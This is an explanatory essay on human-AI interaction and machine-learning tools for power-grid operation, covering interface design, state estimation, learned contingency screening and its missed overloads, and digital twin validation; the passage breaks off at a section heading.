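Suppose a program calculates that losing one power line would push a second line to 112 percent of its limit. One display might show only a red light and a risk score of 87. Another might show both lines, the predicted flow, the limit and the time of the latest measurement. Both displays use the same calculation, but only the second gives the operator something to check. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call people and AI a "joint cognitive system" and want developers to work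 on how well the two interact, rather than simply deploying AI.

### Displays that show relations

The best-developed version of this view is ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in the late 1980s, before today's AI. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) describes it as a way to help operators cope with complexity and with events that designers did not anticipate. Vicente and Rasmussen objected to the usual "single-sensor-single-indicator" display, where each instrument has its own dial and the operator has to combine the readings mentally. In their approach, designers first describe the plant at several levels, from its purposes, through physical balances such as the conservation of mass and energy, down to individual pumps and valves. They then create a display that shows graphically how the readings should relate to one another, so that a fault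 appears as a broken relation.

For example, a water tank has a floor area of 4 square metres, one pipe in and one pipe out. Water does not appear or vanish, so the amount stored must change at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow. The meters read 10 litres a second in and 8 litres a second out, so the tank should gain 2 litres a second and its level should rise by 3 centimetres a minute. Instead the level is falling by 1.5 centimetres a minute, a loss of 1 litre a second. The unexplained loss is 10 − 8 − (−1) = 3 litres a second.

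On a conventional display, the readings for a tank's inflow, outflow and level could all be within their normal ranges, and no alarm would sound. An ecological display could draw the inflow and outflow as two bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows which way the level should be moving, and an arrow beside the tank shows which way it is moving. The operator can see at a glance that the two directions differ.

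The tank may be leaking, or one of the three instruments may be wrong. The picture does not show which, but it helps the operator choose what to try next. If the operator shuts both pipes, the level will keep falling by about 4.5 centimetres a minute if there is a leak of that size, but will hold steady if a flow meter is faulty. Someone can look into the tank to check the level gauge.

This partly answers the sceptics' point about unforeseen interactions, because conservation of mass holds whether or not an engineer imagined the leak. But the method needs a sensor for every term in the balance, and many plants do not have them. It also misses hidden dependencies that break no physical law. In the earlier example, where a town's generator relied on a pump powered by one of the lines, supply would still equal demand after the generator stopped. The display would show the generator's output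 falling to zero, but not that the failed line had caused it.

### Experiments with ecological displays

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) ran one of the most realistic tests, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They tested six licensed crews from a nuclear plant in a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt reactor identical to the plant's. After a day of training, each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them.

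The crews used three kinds of display: a computerised copy of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with added graphics and trend lines, and an ecological display. The ecological version covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six turbine operators. An expert scored their actions against solutions written in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

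The ecological display gave a marked advantage only when crews were monitoring for an unanticipated problem before the first alarm. It made little difference when procedures covered the fault or, contrary to the theory's prediction, once the alarms had started. The pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores. Each crew used each display in only one unanticipated scenario, so the main result rests on six runs per display. The evidence is thin, but it concerns the kind of event for which sceptics expect tools to be least useful.

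Other trials support the same conclusion. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* reports that an ecological display sped up nuclear operators' work in more than 80 percent of cases and cut the frequency of errors by three quarters. The benefit varied with the situation, and the display needed an extra pointer to stop operators from reacting late or too sharply.

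A display that combines readings might let one bad reading distort everything it shows. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to the sensors in a simulated heating and water process. People with the ecological display reached their targets faster than people without it at every noise level. This is reassuring about noisy sensors, but less so about a sensor stuck at a believable wrong value.

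None of these experiments tested an AI tool. They support the general claim that the way a display presents a plant affects how well operators run that same plant. An equally clear display for a machine-learning model will probably be harder to design, because engineers know the law of conservation of mass but often don't know which relations a model has learned.

### What an AI tool would need

Researchers who hold this view therefore propose conditions for the tool itself as well as for its screen. One is that operators can check its output against an independent source. If a tool estimates the flow on a line from a faulty meter, comparing the estimate with that meter's reading will not reveal the error.

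The tool also has to show how uncertain its forecasts are. If it forecasts that a line will reach 96 percent of its limit, operators may not need to respond if the usual error is one percentage point, but they probably do if it is ten. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that fluent language can hide the cues people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. Language-model assistants have this problem, though tracing each number to a solver, as GridMind does, restores some of the cues.

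Operators also need an obvious sign that a tool is out of date. A screen that stopped updating ten minutes ago can look like a screen showing a quiet grid. A small timestamp is easy to miss, so the display might grey out the old values. The model can also be out of date. If a company builds a new line and nobody adds it to the model, the model will give wrong answers even with fresh data.

The most ambitious condition is a two-way exchange, in which the operator can question the tool and redirect it instead of just accepting or rejecting its advice. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has worked this out in some detail. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe three ways to divide the work:

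- The AI gathers information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action.
- The AI and the person both observe, decide and act, and keep each other informed.
- The AI runs whole routines under a person's direction, and the person can take back detailed control if something fails.

Awareness tools belong in the first group. According to the framework, even these tools should do more than make recommendations. Operators should be able to enter their own plan and compare it with the AI's. The AI might also ask whether its suggestion fits what the operator knows, or point out habits in the operator's past decisions. Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations require blind trust, whereas exploring a tool lets people learn where it goes wrong.

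TenneT's GridOptions meets some of these conditions. It looks for ways to prevent congestion (more power than the lines can safely carry) over the next 24 hours. It offers several plans with the evidence for and against each, which gives operators more to think about than a single recommendation. But Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that it still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability, and that information flows only from the tool to the operator.

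In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) want to add the missing exchange as part of Hypervision. This control-room concept aims to bring data and software into one environment, put information in context, recommend actions, and let operators and AI work on a plan together. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, the team asked operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecasts were, so the team designed a different exchange for each timescale.

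A day ahead, the operator has plenty of time but the forecasts disagree, so the operator can ask the AI to test plans made for one weather forecast against another. A few hours ahead, the operator can fix one promising change to the network and ask the AI to build further steps around it. After a sudden outage, the problem is clear but time is short. The operator restricts the search to one region and sets a five-minute limit, the AI looks for plans that would also survive another outage, and the operator chooses from the results. These designs are sensible, but Koster and colleagues did not test whether they improve anyone's decisions.

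Hypervision's single environment also raises the sceptics' worry about merging every source into one picture. A control room could reduce this risk by keeping the raw measurements on a separate screen that does not depend on the AI and having operators use that screen regularly.

### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on adding AI to operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* contains several of the same conditions. Companies should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. If they choose AI, they should train staff to check it against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when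 it is wrong. They should learn the states in which the AI fails, and compare the number of false alarms they expect from it with the number of real events. They should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and plan how to bypass the AI.

In their voluntary advice, the agencies also accept part of the sceptics' case. They write that adding AI "inevitably generates new failure states", and list a higher risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions". They think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and leave open whether current methods of explaining AI are good enough for such use.

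European law is stricter in its wording. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires effective human oversight, and Mussi and colleagues note that it treats energy and mobility as high-risk sectors. But Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the legal meaning of the oversight requirement is still unclear.

### Whether a "human in the loop" means anything

Wilson and colleagues object more broadly to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think makes AI systems sound safe without describing what the human does. Early remote-controlled machines had a real loop, because sensors sent information to a person whose commands went back to the machine. Most AI decision systems have no such return path. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. CISA and its partners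 also use the phrase, and list safety and reliability among the benefits of having a human in the loop without citing evidence.

The criticism is fair, and supporters of the design view can accept it. For example, if a tool makes 20 recommendations an hour and each takes five minutes to check, one operator can check at most 12 of them. The other eight go through unchecked, even if the procedure requires a human to approve every one.

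Endsley warns that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when necessary. Design may not solve this problem, because a tool that meets every condition above could still weaken supervision by being almost always right. Endsley cites two meta-analyses in which greater transparency improved people's situation awareness, while Mussi and colleagues consider the evidence on human performance limited. Endsley therefore wants developers to test people and AI together, in realistic conditions, before anyone relies on them. Testers could insert wrong advice into control-room simulator exercises and count how often operators catch it.

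### Predictions that separate the three views

Optimists, sceptics and design researchers expect different results from tests like this one. They disagree most clearly about the following situations:

| Situation | Optimists | Sceptics | Design researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators face an unfamiliar combination of faults | The tool helps them find the cause sooner | The tool misses it or gives them a second thing to diagnose | The tool helps if it shows relations and operators can question it |
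| The tool gives wrong advice | Operators usually catch the error | Operators usually follow the advice | Operators catch the error if they have time and an independent check |
| Engineers make the model more accurate but leave the display alone | Operators understand more | Operators check less | Operators forecast better but understand little more |
| The tool fails during a shift | Operators work as they did before they had it | Operators lack the skills or staff to manage | Operators manage if the failure is obvious and they have practised |
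| The tool works well for several years | The system becomes safer | The company uses the improvement to run closer to its limits | The result depends on managers as much as on design |

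## Can machine learning see a power grid's state and dangers sooner?

Before an operator can question a tool's advice, the tool must work out the grid's state and which failures would be dangerous. Grid companies already do both with physics-based software that works well most of the time, so a machine-learning tool has to outperform it.

### How software estimates the state of a grid

Engineers describe the steady state of a grid by the voltage at every bus. Each voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which is the timing of its wave compared with that of a reference bus. With these voltages and the electrical properties of each line, software can calculate every power flow. But ordinary meters do not measure angles, and the readings they do give contain errors. The standard model is

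z = h(x) + e

Here x is the list of unknown voltages and angles, z is the list of meter readings, and e is the list of meter errors. The function h gives the reading each meter would show if the state were x and the meter were perfect. The usual method, weighted least squares, finds the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Each term squares one meter's residual and divides it by the variance of that meter's error, so accurate meters count for more. Because h is not linear, the software starts from a guess, treats h as linear near that guess, solves the easier problem, and repeats from the new answer until the answer barely changes. Sometimes the answer never settles and operators get no estimate, as happened in the hours before the 2003 blackout.

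The method also needs the grid to be observable, meaning that the measurements determine the state. A grid with N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns, because the reference bus has a known angle. Formally, the matrix of derivatives of h must have rank 2N − 1. Having that many meters is not enough, since a hundred extra meters in one city do not help determine voltages in another. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, cite a rule of thumb of four measurements per bus and report that the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec uses between 3.2 and 4.6.

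The spare measurements make it possible to catch a faulty meter. Suppose three meters measure the flow on one line and read 100, 102 and 140 megawatts, each with a standard deviation of 2. The meters are equally accurate, so the best estimate is their average, 114. The residuals are −14, −12 and 26, and

J = (14² + 12² + 26²) / 2² = 1,016 / 4 = 254

If the meters were working normally, J would follow a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. J would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5 percent of the time, so a value of 254 means something is wrong. The software removes the reading of 140, which has the largest residual, and recalculates the estimate. The estimate becomes 101 and J falls to 0.5, well below the new limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

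With only the first and third meters, the estimate would be 120 and J would be 200. The software would detect a fault but could not identify the faulty meter. With one meter, J would be zero whatever the reading, so the software could not detect any error. The test also misses errors that agree with one another, which someone falsifying measurements would try to create. If h contains the wrong data for a line, good meters can look faulty.

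### Too many combinations to simulate

The control room next uses the estimate to simulate failures. For a grid with 10,000 elements, if each simulation takes 10 milliseconds, the work grows like this:

| Elements lost together | Number of cases | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | about 50 million | 5.8 days |
| 3 | about 167 billion | 53 years |

With a thousand processors, checking the pairs would take about eight minutes, but the triples would still take 19 days, and the state of the grid changes constantly. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, evaluates roughly the first row of the table, about 10,000 contingencies, every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*.

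To save time, the industry often uses a simplification called DC power flow. It assumes that every voltage magnitude is normal, that lines have no resistance, and that angles differ little between neighbouring buses. These assumptions make the equations linear and quick to solve. But the method can't detect low voltages, and its flow estimates become less accurate when the grid is under stress. The full calculation, AC power flow, includes voltage magnitudes but has to repeat its steps until the answer settles.

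### What the learned methods do

Machine learning offers a third option, a surrogate model, which is a learned model that approximates a slower physical simulation. For grids, developers mostly use graph neural networks, because a grid is already a graph of buses joined by lines. A typical one works as follows:

1. Developers run a conventional solver on many versions of a grid, with different demand, generation and outages, to produce training examples.
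2. The network stores a list of numbers for each bus, starting with what is known there, such as demand.
3. In each layer, it updates every bus's list using the lists of neighbouring buses and the properties of the lines between them.
4. After the last layer, it converts the lists into voltages and angles.
5. During training, an algorithm compares these with the solver's answer and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

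To simulate an outage, the software deletes a line from the graph and runs the trained network once. For state estimation, the inputs are noisy meter readings with gaps, and the output is again the voltages and angles.

In a graph neural network, information moves only one line per layer, so a network with four layers can't carry the effect of a failure to a bus five lines away. Adding layers makes it slower and tends to blur the differences between buses. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) studied local distribution grids and found that information from distant buses could help, depending on the layout and the available data. It also tested a network whose workings are easier to interpret. That network was less accurate than a standard one, so operators may have to give up some accuracy if they want to know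 why the tool gave its answer.

Physics-informed networks learn from the laws of power flow as well as from examples. The simplest designs add a penalty during training whenever the predicted voltages imply that power appears or vanishes at a bus. Others build the equations into the network, as Pagnier and Chertkov did in Power-GNN. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that Power-GNN outperformed conventional neural networks on large systems.

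GENCO, which Puech and colleagues built at IBM Research with Hydro-Québec and others, repeatedly checks its predictions against the physics. In each round, it predicts the voltages, calculates the line flows from the ordinary equations, and finds the mismatch at each bus between the power arriving and the power leaving. It feeds these mismatches into the next round. The training penalty covers every round but gives later ones more weight. This method makes the predicted power flows more likely to balance but doesn't guarantee that they will.

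Most of these networks learn one grid at a time. *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (2024) called for models that learn from many grids and then adapt to new ones. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) describes pretraining in which developers hide some of the values in solved examples and train the model to fill them in, with a penalty for unbalanced power. They can then fine-tune the model on solved examples from the target grid. *GridSFM* (2026) presents a model with 15 million parameters, pretrained on more than 50 grid layouts. It predicts generator settings, which a conventional solver can use as a starting point. This is the safest way to use the prediction because the solver still finishes the calculation and reports if it fails, but it is slower than using the prediction directly.

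### Estimating the state from poor measurements

GENCO has the most informative results on state estimation. Puech and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 simulated scenarios for each of four standard grids, with 14 to 118 buses. They then removed some measurements, added noise and made some readings badly wrong. On the 14- and 30-bus grids, GENCO's median error in voltage magnitude was up to ten times lower than that of weighted least squares, the classical method. On the larger grids, GENCO was less accurate than weighted least squares, although the gap narrowed as the measurements got worse.

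GENCO also always returned an estimate, even when weighted least squares failed to converge. Its error in those cases was only about 11 percent higher than in the others. It performed better when Puech and colleagues gave both methods slightly wrong line data, because it treats the grid model as a guide rather than as exact.

These are good results for poor measurements on small grids, especially since the classical method had the advantage of being given each meter's accuracy. But the wrong readings in the test were off by three standard deviations, which in the three-meter example would be an error of 6 megawatts rather than 40. The test therefore provides little evidence about meters that have failed completely.

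Because a learned estimator always returns an estimate, operators lose the warning they get when the classical method fails to converge. When the meter readings do not determine the grid's state, the estimator has to fill the gap with whatever was typical in its training data. The result will usually be close on an ordinary day, but it could hide unusual conditions.

### Simulating failures faster

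The smallest version of GENCO calculated power flow 28 and 29 times faster than the conventional AC solver on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, respectively. This comparison was fairer than most because Puech and colleagues ran GENCO on one graphics processor and the conventional solver on all 84 cores of a main processor from the same generation, while earlier studies typically used a single core. GENCO took about twice as long as the DC method and had a similar average mismatch of around 1 megawatt per bus, but it also predicted voltages. On grids of up to 500 buses, GENCO was at most about twice as fast as the AC solver, and Puech and colleagues recommend the conventional solver for grids of that size.

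A 29-fold speedup would cut the time for all pairs from 5.8 days to under five hours, and for all triples from 53 years to 1.8 years. Even then, a control room would need many processors to cover the pairs in minutes, and it could not cover the triples.

Accuracy held up fairly well as more elements failed. Puech and colleagues trained a larger version on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with at most two elements out, then tested it with up to 20 out. Its median relative mismatch was 2.85 times lower than the DC method's with one element out and 1.5 times lower with 20 out. For lines loaded to 100–110 percent of their limit, its average error was 0.4 percentage points, which is small enough to recognise most overloads.

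The results on real data are less impressive. Puech and colleagues used a year of records from Hydro-Québec's network, simplified to 1,200 buses. After pretraining on simulated data and fine-tuning on 15,000 real snapshots, GENCO had an average mismatch of 3.36 megawatts on real snapshots not used in training, compared with 1.1 on simulated data for the same network. On this measure, the decades-old DC approximation was slightly better, at 2.90 megawatts on the real snapshots. Brookhaven Lab describes the validation as successful and as a major milestone for the industry. It does show that GENCO can work on a real network, but the snapshots were outputs of Hydro-Québec's own state estimator, so the test did not show whether GENCO could estimate the state from raw readings.

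All these calculations describe a grid that has settled after a failure. In a fast cascade, generators swing against one another and protective devices react before the grid settles. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026) uses a single learned model to simulate these movements. The model reproduced the response of nine small grids to events such as short circuits, with a median normalised squared error between 0.0007 and 0.010. This is promising, but the largest of the nine grids had only 163 components.

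### Why average accuracy misleads

Dangerous cases are rare, so a tool can miss all of them and still look accurate. In the Texas test data, only 1,979 of about 28 million line loadings were overloads. A program that classified every loading as safe would have been right 99.993 percent of the time.

If 5,000 of the 50 million pairs in the earlier example are dangerous, a screen that catches 99.9 percent of them still misses five. If the misses are random, the operators have removed nearly all of the risk. But if the screen misses those pairs because they involve unusual interactions, they may be the cases that operators would also be slowest to understand.

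A useful test therefore counts missed dangers. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026), in *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, did this for GridFM, an earlier open-source foundation model. They fine-tuned it on a 118-bus grid with one or two lines out and tested it on 200,000 scenarios with one to five out. It took 0.36 milliseconds per scenario, against 6.73 for the AC calculation and 0.59 for the DC method. Their detection rates imply these results for every 1,000 overloaded lines:

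| Method | Overloads caught | Overloads missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridFM | 736 | 264 | about 630 |
| GridFM with a safety margin | 931 | 69 | about 1,930 |
| DC power flow | 801 | 199 | about 7,050 |

On its own, GridFM missed more than a quarter of the overloads, worse than the DC method. The improvement came from the safety margin, which Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis set by conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to estimate how far off its predictions may be. They ran the model on about 20,000 further cases with known answers and recorded its error for each line. They then chose a margin q large enough to cover the error in 90 percent of cases. The screen flags a line if its predicted loading plus q exceeds 100 percent. With a margin of 6 points, for example, it would flag a line with a predicted loading of 96 percent.

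This improves on the DC method, with fewer misses and far fewer false alarms, but 69 misses in 1,000 is still well short of 99.9 percent detection. The 90 percent guarantee covers all line loadings, most of which are safe, so the errors outside the margin could still fall mainly on the overloads. Something similar happened on a smaller 24-bus grid, where a version of the model trained only on single outages caught just 52 percent of overloads even with the margin. A version trained on one to five outages caught 97 percent.

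Summary scores can hide the same problem. Microsoft's *GridFM* page reports that GridSFM can classify a scenario as feasible (some generator settings would keep the grid within its limits) or infeasible with 95.3 percent balanced accuracy, and suggests using this to screen contingencies. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on feasible and infeasible scenarios, so it is a better measure than plain accuracy when one group is rare. But if the two rates were equal, the classifier would still label 47 of every 1,000 infeasible scenarios as feasible.

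### New layouts and rare states

A detection rate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tested GENCO, GridSFM and a third model, LUMINA, on conditions outside their training data.

On a 118-bus grid, the error of a fine-tuned GENCO rose up to 5.5 times after line outages and up to 20 times after a line was added, though it stayed below the DC method's error. Jolotia and Pareek explain the larger increase after an addition using the matrix that describes how strongly the buses are connected. Every outage weakens the connections, so no mixture of the outages in the training data resembles a grid with an extra line, and the model has to extrapolate. Their argument uses the DC approximation, so they treat it only as a guide to the full AC problem.

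When Jolotia and Pareek added one heavily loaded short line to a 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's error in generation cost stayed at 1.1 percent. But its settings would have pushed nearby generators far beyond their limits for reactive power, which supports voltage. The average violation rose from 23 to 482 percent of the generators' permitted range. A utility that checked only the cost error would have thought the model was working well.

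Completely new grids were harder still. LUMINA predicted generator outputs five times more accurately than the DC method on a grid from its training data, but 17 times less accurately on an unfamiliar grid that looked similar in size and structure. Puech and colleagues found that GENCO also needed local data. Without fine-tuning, its average mismatch on the 118-bus grid was 11.07 megawatts, against 2.30 for the DC method. After fine-tuning on 1,000 solved examples from that grid, its mismatch fell to 1.93 megawatts.

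A grid company knows months ahead that it is building a line, so it can generate new examples and retrain the model for the new layout. Rare operating states are a more serious problem because an emergency may create one within minutes.

The clearest example is voltage collapse. As demand rises, voltage falls slowly at first and then steeply, until the grid reaches a maximum load beyond which the power-flow equations have no solution. The three models were trained mainly on the gentle part of this curve, with total demand no more than about 25 percent above normal. When Jolotia and Pareek raised the load on the 118-bus grid past that range, GENCO's predicted voltage fell much more slowly than the true voltage did. At the maximum load, its voltage error was hundreds of times larger than in normal conditions. An operator relying on that prediction would see a moderately low voltage while the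 grid was close to collapse.

That test was severe, because the limit on this grid was at least 2.45 times normal demand. On the 2,000-bus grid, the limit was only 1.31 times normal demand, but LUMINA's error still reached 16 times that of the DC method, while GridSFM stayed more accurate than the DC method up to the limit. LUMINA had trained on demand up to 1 percent above normal and GridSFM on demand up to 20 percent above, so broader training probably helps a great deal. It may also involve a trade-off, because when Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on more cases close to the limit, it improved on those cases but got worse on ordinary ones.

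### Checking what the screen passes over

Supporters can answer much of this well, because a learned screen does not have to produce the final result. Brookhaven Lab says that GENCO is not currently positioned as a replacement for established real-time tools. It recommends a workflow in which GENCO evaluates all the scenarios, automatic checks pick out the critical or suspicious ones, and a conventional solver recalculates those.

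This deals well with false alarms. Suppose a screen catches 4,995 of the 5,000 dangerous pairs, and a third of its alarms are real. It will flag about 15,000 pairs, which a full simulation can check in two and a half minutes at 10 milliseconds each. But the other five dangerous pairs are among the nearly 50 million that the screen passed, which are never simulated. Checking a random 100,000 of those would take 17 minutes and have only about a 1 percent chance of including any of the five. If the check found no dangerous pairs, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 1,500 remained.

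The mismatch at each bus partly solves this problem, because software can calculate it for every case without knowing the true answer. A large mismatch is a good reason to run the full simulation, even if the screen has classified the case as safe. But a normal-looking mismatch doesn't prove that the answer is right. When Jolotia and Pareek made some lines in the 118-bus grid up to ten times longer, LUMINA went from being five times more accurate than the DC method to being less accurate than it. LUMINA doesn't take line length into account, so it gave the same answer every time, and its mismatch stayed at 136 megawatts.

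The check is also likely to be weakest near voltage collapse, where a small change in power causes a large change in voltage. A prediction can then almost balance the power and still get the voltage badly wrong. For example, if a mismatch of 1 megawatt normally goes with a voltage error of 0.02 percent, the same mismatch could go with an error of 2 percent when the voltage is 100 times more sensitive.

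In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) train a generative model to propose severe combinations of outages for the grid's current state. They run a full simulation only on these proposals, to avoid scoring every combination. On a 39-bus grid, this reduced the search for severe combinations of six outages from 197 minutes to about half a second.

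Mai and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing how many proposals to check. If each proposal has at least a probability p of being severe, the chance that none of B independent proposals is severe is at most (1 − p)^B. With p at 5 percent, 135 proposals bring this chance below one in 1,000. But following the rule only makes it likely that at least one severe combination is found, and an operator needs to know about all the serious ones. They also state a theorem about covering the most severe cases, but its proof misapplies a standard probability bound. Even a corrected version would only describe how many of the proposals are severe, so it wouldn't show how many severe combinations the model had missed.

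Mai and colleagues' method may also miss the interactions that matter for Perrow's theory. They express the severity of a combination of outages as the sum of each outage's effect plus terms for interactions between pairs, which are the part operators fail to foresee. The program that selects training examples for the generative model has learned only from the intact grid and single outages. It can guess at interactions from the grid's layout, but it may still discard a pair of outages that are harmless separately and dangerous together.

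The screens can still be useful, because most control rooms don't test every pair today. A tool that finds 4,995 dangerous pairs is much better than not testing pairs at all, provided that it adds to the existing checks. Fully simulating all 10,000 single losses takes only 100 seconds on one processor in the example, so there is little reason to use a learned model for that.

### A test on real operating data

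Published benchmarks can't show how a screen would perform in a control room, and the European projects closest to operators haven't shown it either. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project that plans to test its methods on real grids and aims eventually to build a control-room adviser. AI4REALNET has drawn up 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, but the project tests its tools in simulation.

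A decisive test would run a learned tool alongside the existing software for at least a year, without showing its results to the operators. The developers would finalize the model before the test began and update it only as they would in normal use. The tool would receive the raw measurements as they arrived, including late and faulty ones. The test period would need to include heatwaves, storms, major maintenance and newly built lines, because a year of quiet days would mostly repeat the conditions in the training data.

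Engineers could test a learned state estimator against a classical one by withholding the readings of some accurate meters from both and comparing how well each predicts them. This avoids treating the classical estimate as the truth. They should report the errors separately for the most stressed hours and for the times when the classical method failed.

To test the screen, the engineers would need to simulate the cases it passed as well as those it flagged. They could do this afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the answer. A thousand processors could work through all 50 million pairs for one moment in about eight minutes, and for 1,000 moments in six days. The engineers could then count the dangerous pairs that the screen missed and compare that count with the number missed by a DC screen given the same time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a screen misses fewer than one dangerous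 case in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent dangerous cases with no misses. Pairs from the same afternoon are not independent, since one error could affect hundreds of them, so the test would need cases from many separate periods of stress.

Simulations cannot reveal errors in the physical model they share with the screen. To find those errors, the engineers could compare the tool's last prediction before each real outage that year with the measurements taken afterwards. There would be far fewer real outages than simulated ones, and most would involve a single element.

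If the tool found more of the dangerous pairs than the DC screen in the same time, in both stressed and quiet hours, the optimists would be right that machine learning can reveal some dangers sooner. But if its misses clustered in the stressed hours, the sceptics would be right about the cases that matter most, even if the tool performed well on average.

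## Does the digital twin match the plant?

A faster simulation of failures is of little use if its model of the equipment is wrong. Digital twin developers try to reduce such errors by updating the model with data from the real equipment as it runs.

### What makes a model a twin

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual copy that mimics the structure and behaviour of a particular system, updates with data from it, can predict what it will do, and informs decisions about it. A digital twin of a refinery has to describe that refinery as it is today, after years of wear and repairs, whereas an ordinary simulation may describe a typical refinery or the refinery as designed. Experts told the committee that the term has no agreed definition, so buyers can infer little about a product from the label "digital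 twin".

The committee considers the two-way exchange between model and plant central. It works as a loop:

1. Sensors, inspections and operating logs supply data.
2. Software uses the data to update the model's state, such as the current temperatures, and its parameters, such as how well a cooler transfers heat.
3. The model predicts what will happen, for example if the plant raises its output. It may use surrogate models for speed.
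4. A person or an automatic controller acts on the prediction, and the next measurements show whether it was right.

With an awareness tool, a person takes the last step.

Companies gain more from a model if the control room, the planners and the neighbouring operators all use it. Suppose engineers have lowered a line's limit from 500 to 450 megawatts, but only the control room's model has the new figure. The planners approve maintenance that will push 480 megawatts through the line, and the control room discovers the problem on the day of the work. With a shared model, the planners would have seen it weeks earlier.

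### Three kinds of mismatch

A twin can differ from its plant because a parameter is wrong, because the model lacks part of the structure, or because its data are stale. Engineers look for all three in the residuals.

A wrong parameter usually leaves a residual that changes smoothly with the plant's load, and correcting the one number removes it at every load.

Missing structure is harder to find. In the earlier town with the unrecorded pump, the residual appeared only when a line failed, and no change to a line rating or generator size would have explained it. If engineers need a different parameter value for each situation to make the twin fit, the model is probably missing some structure.

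When the twin's data are stale, a residual often appears suddenly after somebody changes the plant, so the cause may be recorded in the maintenance log. A frozen sensor feed is harder to notice because the residual can stay small while the plant runs steadily. Real instrument readings fluctuate slightly, so a reading that stays exactly the same for ten minutes is suspicious.

### A correction that works only today

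A cooler in a process plant shows how a twin can fit its data and still give dangerous advice. The heat it removes, Q, depends on the area of its metal surface, A, the temperature difference across that surface, ΔT, and a heat-transfer coefficient, U:

Q = U × A × ΔT

The cooler removes 1 megawatt through 50 square metres, and the twin assumes that U is 500 watts per square metre per kelvin. It therefore predicts a temperature difference of

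ΔT = 1,000,000 / (500 × 50) = 40 K

But deposits on the metal (fouling) have cut U to 400. The true difference is 50 K, and the residual is 10 K. An engineer in a hurry adds a fixed 10 K to every prediction, and the twin's predictions now match the thermometers.

The plant then plans to raise the heat load by 20 percent. It must keep the temperature difference below 59 K.

| Heat removed | True difference | Twin with fixed correction | Twin with U corrected to 400 |
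|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 MW | 40 K | 42 K | 40 K |
| 1.0 MW | 50 K | 50 K | 50 K |
| 1.2 MW | 60 K | 58 K | 60 K |

The twin with the fixed correction predicts that the plant will stay within its limit after the increase, but the plant crosses it. As long as the plant stays at 1 megawatt, the residual is zero and nobody has a reason to doubt the correction. The twin is wrong only about the increase, which is what the operator wants to check.

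Correcting U fixes the prediction, but one reading isn't enough to establish that U was wrong. A thermometer that reads 10 K too high would produce the same residual. The corrected model would then predict later readings at the same load perfectly, even though the real temperature difference was 10 K lower. Changing the load slightly would distinguish this fault from fouling, but it would not distinguish fouling from a heat meter that reads 1 megawatt when the true figure is 1.25. Both give a temperature difference of 50 K now and 60 K when the meter reads 1.2 megawatts. To tell those two apart, the engineer needs a separate measurement, such as the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water.

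Software can automate some of this work. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) uses standard measures of model accuracy to detect when a twin has departed from its system, then re-estimates the twin's parameters from past data. The paper demonstrates the method on a gantry crane of the kind that ports use. The method suits problems like the fouled cooler, but an automatic update can also hide the fault. Once the software has changed U from 500 to 400, the residual disappears, although the cooler still needs cleaning. A good display would therefore show the operator how U has changed over time. Re-estimation can also hide missing structure, because the software may find a parameter value that compensates for the missing part under the conditions covered by the data.

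### The western blackout of August 1996

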